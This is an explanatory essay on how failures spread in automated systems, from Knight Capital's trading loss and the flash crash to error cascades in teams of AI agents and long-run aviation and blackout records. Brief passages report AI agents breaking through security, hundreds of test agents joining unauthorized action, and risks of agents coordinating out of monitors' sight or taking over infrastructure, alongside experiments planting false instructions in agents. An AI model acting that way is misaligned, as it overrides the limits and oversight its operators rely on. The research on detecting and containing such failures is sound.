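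Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account, but they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from because the account held positions from several sources. Their monitoring program didn't display the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

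The technology team looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those servers too. They had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Senior staff saw the trouble at the opening, so most of the 45 minutes probably went to diagnosis and failed repairs. Wiener's warning about the different time scales of people and machines applies here, but the team had enough time to disconnect the router.

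If Knight's losses grew at an even rate, they grew by about $10.2 million a minute, and a halt after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million and saved $409 million. The rate was probably uneven, because the losses came from the positions Knight was left holding, and the failed repair added to the unwanted orders. The first five minutes may therefore have cost less than $51 million, in which case a halt would have saved more.

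With so much at stake, staff could have justified disconnecting the router on very little evidence. If a needless disconnection would have cost $2 million, disconnecting was worth the risk even with only a one in 200 chance that the fault was real and would otherwise run for another 40 minutes.

An automatic limit would have been faster still. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions appeared, but no program enforced it. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an enforced limit would have stopped the orders almost at once. A limit that low might have interrupted ordinary business, since the account had other uses. But if the positions and losses had grown at a steady rate, even a $100 million limit would have taken effect after about 41 seconds and held the loss to about $7 million.

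Knight could have learned this from a smaller failure in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using test data after a drill. The company fixed that system without asking whether others could also send bad orders. Wildavsky's case for trial and error assumes that people will draw a wider lesson from a small loss than Knight did. When it announced the $12 million settlement, the SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which already required brokers to block orders beyond preset limits.

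### The five-second halt in the flash crash

A trading halt is an automatic pause in a financial market after a large price move. Its best-known success came in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, major share indices were already down over 4 per cent that afternoon when they fell a further 5 to 6 per cent in minutes, then recovered almost as quickly.

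The official report traces the fall to a mutual fund company that began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. Eastern time. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The fund's program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

Trading volume doesn't reliably show how many people want to buy. If traders pass the same 10,000 contracts among themselves three times, the volume is 30,000. A program set to sell 9% of volume then sells 2,700 contracts instead of 900, although no new buyer has appeared.

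High-frequency traders did some of this trading. Their programs buy and sell very often and rarely hold much for long. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used confidential exchange records to identify 16 high-frequency trading accounts. These traders bought at first as prices fell but never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the fund's sales. Shortly before the halt, they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively while prices fell further.

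Kirilenko and colleagues found no significant change in how these traders adjusted their holdings to prices during the fall, compared with the previous three days. Their programs apparently behaved as usual while the market was running out of buyers. By 2:45:28, the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day.

The exchange's computers then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. They were set to do so whenever a chain of waiting orders would otherwise move the price by more than six index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not trade. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the fall.

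Nobody could have diagnosed the problem during the five-second pause. The exchange had decided in advance what would trigger a pause. The pause covered only one market, and many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. Regulators and exchanges responded with a trial of halts for individual shares. The Associated Press' *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 ‘flash crash’* describes rules under which a move of 10 per cent within five minutes stopped trading in a large company's shares for another five.

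The timing alone doesn't show that the pause caused the recovery. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause let buyers return and ultimately led to the rally, but the company was praising its own safeguard. An official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, though members warned that five seconds might be too short after major news. The fund had sold fewer than half of its contracts when the pause began, so the end of its selling can't explain the recovery. This makes it more plausible that the pause helped, but a single event can't rule out that prices were about to recover anyway.

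The cause of the fall is also in dispute. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some traders doubted the official account, in which high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth like a hot potato. The data company Nanex argued that none of the fund's orders were designed to trade immediately, but Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of its sell orders were. In a 2014 draft of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had contributed to the crash without causing it. In the published version, they draw no causal conclusion from how the traders' holdings moved with prices.

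### When a halt speeds up selling

An approaching trading halt can also make people sell sooner. Someone who needs cash that day has a reason to sell before the price reaches the point where trading stops. If many people do this, they push the price to that point. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) describes how it could work.

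China's stock market halts in January 2016 seem to have worsened the selling they were meant to calm. A 5 per cent fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. On 7 January the market reached both limits within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the scheme after four trading days. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, so the halts may not have been the only cause of the falls.

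The length of a halt probably matters a great deal. Investors have good reason to rush to trade before a halt that lasts until the next day, but hardly anyone needs to avoid a five-second pause. China's two limits were also close together, so investors who saw the first halt knew that a further fall of about 2 percentage points would stop them from trading until the next day.

### Bainbridge's ironies

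An automatic halt deals with trouble that its designers could describe beforehand, and people have to deal with the rest. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who consider operators unreliable still leave them the tasks nobody knows how to automate. If a machine handles 99 of every 100 faults, an operator who used to deal with 100 a year now deals with one, and it is likely to be among the hardest.

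This operator needs more skill than average but gets less practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, but one who is out of practice makes it swing above and below the target and may not know whether the fault or their own corrections are causing the swings. Operators also need time to work out what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who run a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which is impossible for someone called to an emergency.

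People can't reliably catch failures by watching an automated system. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Making operators log the readings helps little, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, so that the operator takes over only when the fault is already out of control.

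Some operators apparently preferred to do the work themselves. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual control.

Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have, but she had no measurements of the loss. Some recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

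Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients, about a fifth less often. The size of the fall is quite uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study was not a randomised trial of exposure to AI, and it had only 19 doctors. A change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the difference. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations, so the doctors may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off, which would be easier to reverse. Lost skill or reduced attention would be a problem for a clinic whose AI breaks down, but the study doesn't show that patients did worse overall, since the AI may find growths that doctors miss.

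### AI agents as first responders

Software engineers take turns being on call to deal with outages at any hour. Tane (2026) argued in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that this job should go to AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. The agents would investigate alerts, repair what they could and call a person only for something new, with the evidence already gathered. Tane has founded a company based on this idea.

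Agents could shorten the two steps that often take longest, noticing a failure and diagnosing it. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes being told at 10 p.m. that about 44 tests of a new service were not running. He would once have spent about an hour investigating and fixing this. The company's AI model, Claude, found that the tests had disappeared when someone turned on a setting that morning. Anthropic sells Claude, though, and missing tests are less urgent than an outage that cuts off customers.

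The software engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, agrees that agents will fix many problems, but he worries about an outage that they keep trying to fix and can't. People would join only after the failed repairs had made matters worse, and would have to understand the agents' actions as well as the original fault. They might even have to fight agents that were still making changes.

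This is a prediction, and Hochstein gives no example of such an outage. People can also make this mistake without AI, as Knight's technology team did when it removed the good code from seven servers. Hochstein would presumably reply that engineers can usually predict what a colleague will do. He cites an incident at the AI company OpenAI, whose agents pursued their goals by breaking through security in ways no reasonable colleague would.

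AI diagnosis is also uneven. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk about his work as a reliability engineer at Anthropic, Alex Palcuie rated AI as superhuman at reading system records but weak at telling causes from coincidences. According to daily.dev's *Fixing Claude with Claude*, the AI once diagnosed a shortage of capacity when the actual fault was a broken cache, which stores results for reuse. An agent free to act on that diagnosis might have added servers and left the cache broken.

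Whether agents reduce total harm depends on how bad their failures are. Suppose a company has 100 outages a year, and people fix each one in an hour. Agents fix 95 of them in five minutes each, saving 5,225 minutes, but prolong the other five. Total downtime still falls unless the agents add more than about 17 hours to each of those five. But the hardest outages are often the largest. If those five each affect 20 times as many users as the others, users lose more time overall once the agents add more than about 52 minutes to each.

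The people called to those five outages would also have lost the practice they used to get from the other 95. Palcuie shares Bainbridge's worry about fading skills, although he uses AI for this work himself.

Google's *AI in SRE* discusses agents for complex on-call work and the rules that should govern them. A cautious company could let agents read everything but make only changes that people can easily undo. It could also require agents to call a person after two failed repairs, and give that person a single control that suspends every agent. Easy outages would take somewhat longer to fix under these rules, but people would still be able to understand the hard ones.

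### Stop controls and manual fallback

A stop control must keep working when the system around it fails, and the person who sees the danger must have permission to use it. Aircraft carrier crews let even a junior sailor halt flight operations. Knight Capital's staff would not have had to find the fault before acting if they had been told to disconnect the router whenever unexplained positions passed a set size.

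Stopping a machine is dangerous when people depend on it from moment to moment. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, but noted that an aircraft in flight has to be stabilised instead. The controllers in November 2026 held departures but kept landing the aircraft already in the air. In Spain, each generator that disconnected to protect itself made the voltage problem worse for the rest. Knight would still have held billions of dollars in unwanted shares after disconnecting its router, and selling them all at once could have moved prices against it.

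Designers therefore need to choose a condition that the system can safely stay in while people work out what is wrong. If a failure takes several minutes to develop, an operator may be able to bring the system to that condition by hand. For failures that take only seconds, Bainbridge thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, whatever it cost. If no such response was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she argued, nobody should build the plant.

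If a service has to continue without its machines, staff need practice running it by hand. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator if that wasn't feasible. Half an hour of practice in an eight-hour shift is about 6 per cent of working time. A simulator avoids the risk of mistakes on the real system, but it can't reproduce unknown faults, so she advised teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses.

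A rehearsal can also show that the fallback needs the system it is meant to replace. A hospital might discover that the only copies of its paper forms are stored on the server that has failed. Palcuie has a similar problem at work, because when Claude goes down he has to repair it without Claude's help.

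## Do errors grow or die out among AI agents?

When AI agents work in a team, another agent often reads a result before any person does, so a mistake can pass through several agents before anyone can intervene. Wiener's side expects agents to pass on and enlarge one another's mistakes, while the opposing side expects agents to catch most of these mistakes. Hammond and colleagues listed spreading errors as a possible failure in 2025. Experiments published in 2026 tried to measure the spread and found that errors sometimes grew and sometimes shrank.

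### How a mistake reaches the next agent

Developers build most current agents around a language model, a program that produces text in response to text. Software copies one agent's output into the next agent's input, as a message or a shared file.

Suppose one agent reads a supplier's contract, a second schedules the payment, and a third tells the supplier when to expect it. If the first agent records the contract's 60-day payment term as 30 days, the second schedules the payment a month early and the third gives the supplier the wrong date. The second and third agents haven't seen the contract, so they have no sign that the figure is wrong.

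In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count an agent as having adopted an error if it states the error or if its conclusion would fail without it. By that test the third agent has adopted the mistake, but a search for the original wrong words would miss it because the agent's message never mentions 30 days.

Many faulty messages contain nothing false, so a fact-checker would miss errors such as an omitted currency. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 824 records of agents at work and sorted the errors in their messages into four types. Wrong or distorted results made up 37 per cent, missing details 29 per cent, and unclear references, such as two names for one object, 27 per cent. In the remaining 7 per cent, an agent had received work it was not suited to.

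### The arithmetic of a long chain

If a job takes 20 steps, each step is right 95 per cent of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, the job succeeds only 36 per cent of the time:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

A check after each step that catches and repairs 80 per cent of errors cuts the error rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and the job then succeeds 82 per cent of the time:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Both results assume that errors are independent. If the checker tends to overlook the same things as the agent and repairs only 20 per cent of errors, the success rate rises to just 44 per cent. But errors that cluster can also raise a chain's success rate. If all the mistakes fell on the same 5 per cent of jobs, the other 95 per cent would succeed.

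The calculation also leaves out later agents that notice an inherited mistake. Suppose each agent spoils a good result 5 per cent of the time and repairs a bad one 30 per cent of the time. The share of bad results then levels off, however long the chain, at

new errors / (new errors + repairs) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30) ≈ 14%

The 20-step job would end correctly about 86 per cent of the time instead of 36. If agents repaired only 5 per cent of bad results, half the results would eventually be wrong. The repair rate therefore matters as much as the error rate, and finding it requires testing the agents together.

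### From recorded failures to planted errors

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues studied more than 1,600 recorded runs from seven frameworks (software packages for building teams of agents). They found 14 types of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, misunderstandings between agents, and failures to check the work. In *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Patel, Surendira and colleagues quote the 2025 paper's finding that a single agent using the same model often did better than the team.

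Records of failed runs don't show what would have happened without a particular mistake. Later researchers therefore planted known errors, or scored every agent's answer along the way, to see whether mistakes spread or shrank.

Xie and colleagues tested six frameworks. Two arranged their agents in a chain, two in a star around a central agent, and two in a mesh where agents broadcast to one another. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's standing instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up repeating or relying on the notice, even in teams that included a reviewer. The notice moved along the chains one agent at a time, but reached nearly every agent in the meshes within three steps.

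In the two star frameworks, an error planted in the central agent reached every agent, while one planted in a worker reached only 16 per cent in CrewAI and 10 per cent in LangGraph. A central agent can therefore filter out its workers' mistakes and still spread its own, much as the busiest nodes in Motter and Lai's networks did the most damage when they failed.

False claims in ordinary messages spread much less. Xie and colleagues planted them in tasks on data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge, and the claims seldom reached the final result. The exception was the MetaGPT framework on mathematics problems, where 47 per cent of results contained the planted claim. The comparison is rough because the researchers counted wrong final results in these tests instead of affected agents. Still, the agents seem to have treated other agents' claims as open to question, but not standing instructions.

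Xie and colleagues also propose a measure of early growth that resembles the propagation rate for power lines:

R = chance of passing the error on × strength of the links / recovery rate

An error should spread at first if R is above 1. In a mesh of five agents that all read one another, the strength of the links is 4. Xie and colleagues fitted a 37 per cent chance of passing the error on in each round and a recovery rate of 2.5 per cent to their mesh experiments. With these values, R is about 59, so all five agents would soon have the error.

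The measure suits meshes better than chains. In a one-way chain, the strength of the links is zero by this definition, so the formula predicts no growth, even though an error can still travel the whole length. Xie and colleagues call R a heuristic and don't claim that it predicts actual risk.

### Shared errors and local errors

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared errors that every agent received with errors that only one received. The researchers used three Qwen language models and questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several documents. The agents worked in six arrangements: a sequence, a vote, a debate, a hierarchy, repeated feedback and a mesh. The researchers ran each question with and without a planted error.

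When the planted error was in material that the agents shared, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with only about 2 to 4 points when it entered at a single agent. The drop also depended on how the agents were arranged. For one model with a shared error, accuracy fell from 38 to 8 per cent in the mesh but only from 34 to 28 per cent with repeated feedback. The largest model was the most accurate without planted errors, but its teams' accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points when the error was shared.

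A shared error is closer to a common-cause failure than to a cascade. A local error does wider harm only if it cascades, and here local errors mostly did not. This supports Wildavsky on cascades and Wiener on shared inputs.

Local errors spread only weakly, which seems to conflict with the notice that reached every agent in five frameworks. The results may differ because of what the other agents could check. An agent with the original HotpotQA passages can compare a false claim against them, but one told that a data source has moved may have no reason to doubt it.

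Yu and colleagues also tried to predict how errors spread from the behaviour of individual agents. They measured how strongly a change in each agent's input altered its output, multiplied these responses along every path through the team, and added the results. If an error passes through two agents that each transmit half of it, a quarter arrives. If a second path carries the error through only one such agent, another half arrives, making three-quarters in total.

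Across the three models, the correlation between the predicted and measured rankings averaged 0.84, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.47 for a simpler method that related the planted error directly to the final answer. The method was only slightly better than the simpler one at predicting the size of the damage, with an average error of 0.23 against 0.25. An engineer could use it to decide which arrangement to worry about, but not to estimate the damage.

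### Errors that later agents removed

The best evidence that agents correct errors comes from *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026). A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that lacks factual support. The researchers ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. The agents used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B, and each saw the question and all the earlier answers.

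Researchers split each answer into separate claims and used reference facts and an AI judge to score each claim from 0 for full support to 1 for none. In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.42 for the first agent to 0.27 for the last. In chains of two, it fell from 0.41 to 0.35. Of the claims they tracked from one agent to the next, 35 per cent were corrected and 7 per cent got worse.

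However, factual accuracy fell from 78.9 to 76.9 per cent in chains of three agents. Agents deleted 11 per cent of the tracked claims and spoiled or needlessly removed another 4 per cent that had been correct. An agent can make fewer unsupported statements by saying less. A single agent that looked up documents first had a worse hallucination score than the chain but reached 81.5 per cent accuracy.

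The choice of models also accounts for some of the improvement. LLaMA's average score across all its answers matches the average for third agents to six decimal places, which implies that LLaMA always went last in the main experiment. When Jamshidi and colleagues tried other orders, chains ending with LLaMA scored 0.26 or 0.27, while those ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.33 or 0.34. GPT-5.3 had scored about 0.42 when it went first, so reading earlier drafts apparently helped, but by less than the headline figure.

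The paper describes chains of five and seven agents but reports no results for them, so it doesn't show whether errors keep shrinking in longer chains. Scores were lowest for photosynthesis and DNA and highest for black holes and the Roman Empire, which fits the idea that agents do better where facts are easier to check.

In all three experiments, an error's survival seems to have depended on whether later agents could judge it independently, either because they knew the subject or because they held an unaltered copy of the documents. Using a more capable model or calling an agent a reviewer was not enough by itself to stop errors.

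### Questions, checks and votes

Lin and colleagues tested AgentAsk, a small program that monitors each handoff between agents and can ask one of them a short question, such as which unit a number is in. Such questions suit errors caused by missing details or unclear references, which made up over half of the errors they found. On five sets of test problems, AgentAsk raised accuracy by up to 4.69 per cent and added less than 10 per cent to cost and delay.

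A validator checks a message before the next agent can use it. Xie and colleagues built one that splits messages into claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and sends contradictions back for correction. Stricter versions also look up claims they can't confirm. The researchers planted false claims, many imitating official instructions, and compared the validator with agents that reviewed their own work. The table counts only usable answers without the planted error. Companies measure and charge for AI use in tokens, which are small pieces of text.

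| Method | Usable, error-free answers | Tokens for each | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reviews its own work | 32% | 12,749 | 92 seconds |
| Block known contradictions | 88% | 21,227 | 150 seconds |
| Also look up doubtful claims from central agents | 91% | 30,844 | 180 seconds |
| Look up every doubtful claim | 93% | 57,610 | 218 seconds |

If failed runs use as many tokens as successful ones and someone has to repeat them, each good answer takes about 24,000 tokens with the lightest validator and 40,000 with self-review. The validator appears to use far more tokens than self-review only when failed runs are left out. Switching from the lightest validator to the strictest raises the success rate by only five percentage points and more than doubles the tokens, which is probably worthwhile only for work where mistakes have very serious consequences.

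Detecting an error did little good unless the validator could also block it. When Xie and colleagues left the checks on but switched off blocking, only 3 per cent of results stayed free of the planted error, compared with 2 per cent with no protection. Blocking too much, however, can make results unusable. A rival tool that judged whole messages kept 79 per cent of results free of the error, but only 11 per cent were both free of it and usable.

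The successful validator drew new evidence from a knowledge base that the researchers had built for it. A company without a reliable record of the facts might do worse. Yu and colleagues also found that evidence helped. They used their prediction method to choose one agent in each team and gave it retrieved documents. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points, while token use rose by 16 per cent. These teams had no planted errors, so the gain came from preventing ordinary mistakes.

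A checker that shares a model with the agent it checks may miss the agent's errors because it may have learned the same false facts and be swayed by the same wording. The poor results of self-review fit this explanation. So does a comparison by Jamshidi and colleagues, in which a model that revised its own answer scored 0.37 and the chain of three models scored 0.27. But neither experiment isolates the effect of sharing a model, because an agent that reviews its own work also sees its earlier reasoning, and the chain had more steps. A cleaner test would change only the checker's model and keep its task and evidence the same.

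Voting among repeated runs has the same weakness. Patel and colleagues at the AI company Lyzr propose breaking a job into small tasks, running each several times and taking the most common answer. If each run is wrong 5 per cent of the time and errors are independent, a majority of five runs will be wrong just over 0.1 per cent of the time.

Extra runs don't help against shared mistakes, though, just as extra backups don't help if they share a cause of failure. If every run makes the same mistake on 1 per cent of tasks, the vote will be wrong at least 1 per cent of the time, however many runs there are. Patel and colleagues recommend mixing models from different companies, which should help somewhat, although different models often choose the same wrong answer too. Voters also need separate evidence, because five agents that read the same faulty contract can all wrongly report 30 days.

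Patel and colleagues claim a 14,700-fold improvement in reliability, with 47 per cent more delay and, because they use cheaper models, 80 per cent lower costs. The reliability figure equals a 5 per cent error rate divided by their target of 3.4 errors per million, so it may come more from the formula than from measurement. Voting also works only where answers are easy to compare, such as due dates. Five agents asked to write a letter would rarely produce the same one, and if they each calculate a payment, only one of them should send it.

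### Agents from different organisations

A company can put a validator between its own agents, but it can't inspect a supplier's agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share.

| Who governs the agents | Main sources of risk added | Who can apply controls |
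|---|---|---|
| One organisation | Unplanned group behaviour and cascading errors | That organisation |
| Several organisations under agreed rules | Conflicting incentives and agents that others can't inspect | Each organisation, and whoever runs the shared rules |
| Nobody in common | Agents whose identity or conduct nobody can verify, and behaviour across large populations | Each organisation, and many parties acting together |

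Each row of the table adds to the risks in the rows above it, so an organisation whose agents deal with strangers on the internet still has to worry about cascading errors among its own agents. The more serious failures the framework considers include agents coordinating in ways monitors can't detect, messages that people can no longer understand, and groups of agents taking over shared infrastructure.

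The framework calls a condition that makes failure more likely a risk factor, and it distinguishes four kinds of control. Suppose a customer's agent and a supplier's agent arrange deliveries, and both accept a wrong date. The customer can't inspect the supplier's agent, which is a risk factor. Requiring a signed order before either agent acts is a prevention control, and a period in which either side can cancel is a recovery control. Occasionally planting a wrong date to see whether anyone catches it is an assurance activity. These three controls rely on a foundational control, such as a shared record of what each agent sent.

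That record also helps establish whose agent caused a failure. This is harder when messages that each looked reasonable combine to cause harm, or when two companies keep incompatible logs. Reid and colleagues leave each organisation to choose controls according to the harm at stake. Their framework is useful for finding gaps in responsibility, but it doesn't estimate how often the failures happen.

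### From small tests to real deployments

Teams of agents in laboratory studies are more closely connected than most commercial ones. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in several industries and found that in mid-2026 few were deliberately connecting agents to one another. When agents did hand work to customer-service specialists, for example, they usually passed on the whole original request. Details are less likely to be lost this way than in a long chain of summaries.

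Programming tools are an exception, because a main agent often gives parts of a job to several worker agents at once. This arrangement is a star network, so the finding that errors spread furthest when they start at the centre is relevant here. But programmers can run the finished code to see whether it works, a check that the question-answering experiments lacked. Reid and colleagues expect agents to struggle more in fields such as law, where a qualified person has to judge the result.

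Agents may also affect one another when nobody has set them up to work as a team. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's test agents had joined in unauthorized action that July.

The percentages from the experiments don't transfer easily to a workplace. Researchers chose the errors and where to plant them, whereas a company doesn't know how often its agents receive an outdated instruction. The tasks were short and usually had known answers. The experiments also counted wrong answers, not the losses they would cause. A drop in accuracy of two percentage points that hardly matters in a quiz could mean 20,000 more wrong payments a year in a system that makes a million.

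The comparisons are more likely to hold than the percentages, especially the finding that errors in shared material do more harm than errors at one agent. A company can test this on a copy of its own system by planting the same harmless mistake first in the shared instructions, then in the central agent, then in one worker, and counting how many final results change each time.

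## Has the cost of failures risen?

Wiener's prediction was about losses outside the laboratory. Airlines, power companies and data centres have recorded their failures for years or decades, and these records are the closest thing to a test of it.

### Four measures of harm

A rise in the cost of failures can mean that they happen more often, that each one costs more, that the worst one costs more, or that their total cost has grown relative to the amount of work done. These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a payments company has 100 failures in a year, at $1,000 each, while handling a million payments. Ten years later it has 20 failures, at $3,000 each, while handling four million. Failures have become rarer and each costs three times as much, but the failure cost per payment has fallen from 10 cents to 1.5 cents.

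Wiener predicted that the penalty for each error would grow, especially for the worst errors. He did not predict that errors would become more frequent, or that automation would do more harm than good. The company's history would therefore support him, but it would also support Wildavsky's side, which cares most about total losses relative to the work done.

Most records count accidents or outages instead of errors, although one error can cause several accidents. Boeing gave its 737 MAX an automatic system that could push the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The system contributed to two crashes within five months, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft worldwide. Accident statistics record two crashes, which in Wiener's terms were the very large penalty for one error of foresight.

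### Flying as cockpits became more automatic

The best long-term data come from commercial aviation, and they favour Wiener's opponents. According to MIT News' *Study*, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22, a 39-fold improvement. The risk in the group of countries with the worst record was still 36.5 times that in the group with the best. Barnett suggests that better technology, training and official oversight all helped, but the calculation doesn't separate their effects.

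Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of automation because it sorts jets into four generations by cockpit equipment. Each rate in the table is a ten-year average ending around the date shown.

| Generation | In service from | New equipment | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1952 | Early automatic flight systems | 2.45 (early 1980s) |
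| Second | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 (late 2000s) |
| Third | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 (2025) |
| Fourth | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls, which can stop a pilot from exceeding safe limits | 0.04 (2025) |

The rates for the first two generations come from decades when training and air traffic control were also different, so only the last two can reasonably be compared. Even between those two, the rates may differ because the airlines that fly the newest aircraft are richer or better run.

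Airbus also has an interest in the result, because its aircraft made 79 per cent of the fourth generation's flights in 2025. Airbus excludes propeller aircraft, sabotage, terrorism and any accident that investigators have not yet classified. The last exclusion removes the deadliest crash of 2025, which killed 260 people and involved a Boeing 787, a fourth-generation aircraft. Airbus puts the 737 MAX in the third generation, so two crashes that involved a new automatic system count against the older group.

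The figures for particular kinds of accident are more persuasive. The rate of fatal crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground fell by 87 per cent between the second generation and the third, which introduced terrain warnings. The rate of fatal losses of control fell by 91 per cent between the third and the fourth, which introduced fly-by-wire. General improvements in aviation probably account for some of this, but they are unlikely to explain why each kind of accident declined just as the equipment designed to prevent it arrived. Wiener always accepted that safety devices work against known dangers, and engineers had recognised both of these long before.

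According to ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, fatal accidents on scheduled flights by aircraft over 5,700 kg fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, while deaths rose from 296 to 387. Deaths per fatal accident more than tripled, from about 30 to 97. But a single crash accounts for most of that increase, and the other three accidents killed an average of 42 people.

The harm from an aircraft accident is also limited, because each aircraft carries only a few hundred people. The deadliest accident on record is still the 1977 collision of two jumbo jets on Tenerife, which killed 583. A failure in a network that serves every aircraft has no such limit, but accident statistics don't include the thousands of cancellations during the ground stop of November 2026.

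Aviation accident counts depend on the definitions used. For 2025, IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents, eight of them fatal. ICAO counted 85 accidents, four of them fatal, and Airbus counted three fatal accidents. A trend that used one body's figures for the past and another's for the present could show a rise or fall caused only by the change of source.

### What a short record misses

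In 2017, seven people died in accidents on scheduled commercial flights that carried four billion passengers. Barnett (2018), in *Airline Safety*, warned against concluding too quickly that the old differences in risk between countries had almost disappeared. The caution was wise, because the risk per passenger over the next five years was roughly 40 times as high as in 2017, although the later figure also includes deliberate attacks. ICAO (2025) reports that deaths rose from 72 in 2023 to 296 in 2024.

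Such swings are normal when a few large events make up most of the total. Suppose a system loses 1 unit in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 units in the other. Its average loss is

(99 × 1 + 1 × 1,000) / 100 ≈ 11 units a year

About 90 per cent of ten-year records will contain no large loss, since 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. These records will average 1, which is one-eleventh of the true average. A record with one large loss will average about 101, which is about nine times the true average. No ten-year record comes close to the true average, and an observer would need about 300 years of data for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one large loss.

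### Blackouts in North America

Power companies in North America must report any interruption of more than 300 MW or 50,000 customers to NERC, which oversees the reliability of the grid. *Large blackouts in North America* (Hines, Apt and Talukdar, 2009) used these reports to show that large blackouts in the United States did not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006. The number affecting more than 50,000 people stayed at about 12 a year, according to *The 2003 Northeast Blackout* (2008). Americans used much more electricity in 2006 than in 1984, so large blackouts became somewhat rarer relative to the power supplied.

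Companies filed 861 reports in those years, but only about 300 met the criteria, according to lecture slides from Texas A&M University (2025). According to the slides, the data are now dated, partly because researchers' access to information has changed.

Wiener's claim depends more on the size of blackouts than on their number. Their sizes roughly follow a power law, in which

chance that a blackout exceeds size x ∝ 1 / xᵃ

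*Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* found that *a* was about 1 for power lost between 1984 and 2002. Blackouts of more than 10,000 MW were therefore a tenth as common as those of more than 1,000 MW. If sizes had followed an exponential distribution with an average of 1,000 MW, the larger blackouts would have been about 8,000 times rarer than the smaller ones. When *a* is 1, the few blackouts between 10,000 and 100,000 MW account for as much lost power in total as all those between 1,000 and 10,000 MW.

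Later data show the same general pattern. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) used federal records for 2002–2018 and put *a* at 1.31, which makes a blackout ten times as large about 20 times as rare. This value is higher than the earlier one, but the two cannot show whether very large blackouts became more or less likely, because the later study measured customers affected instead of power lost and dropped records that gave no usable number of customers. Very large blackouts were a serious possibility in both periods.

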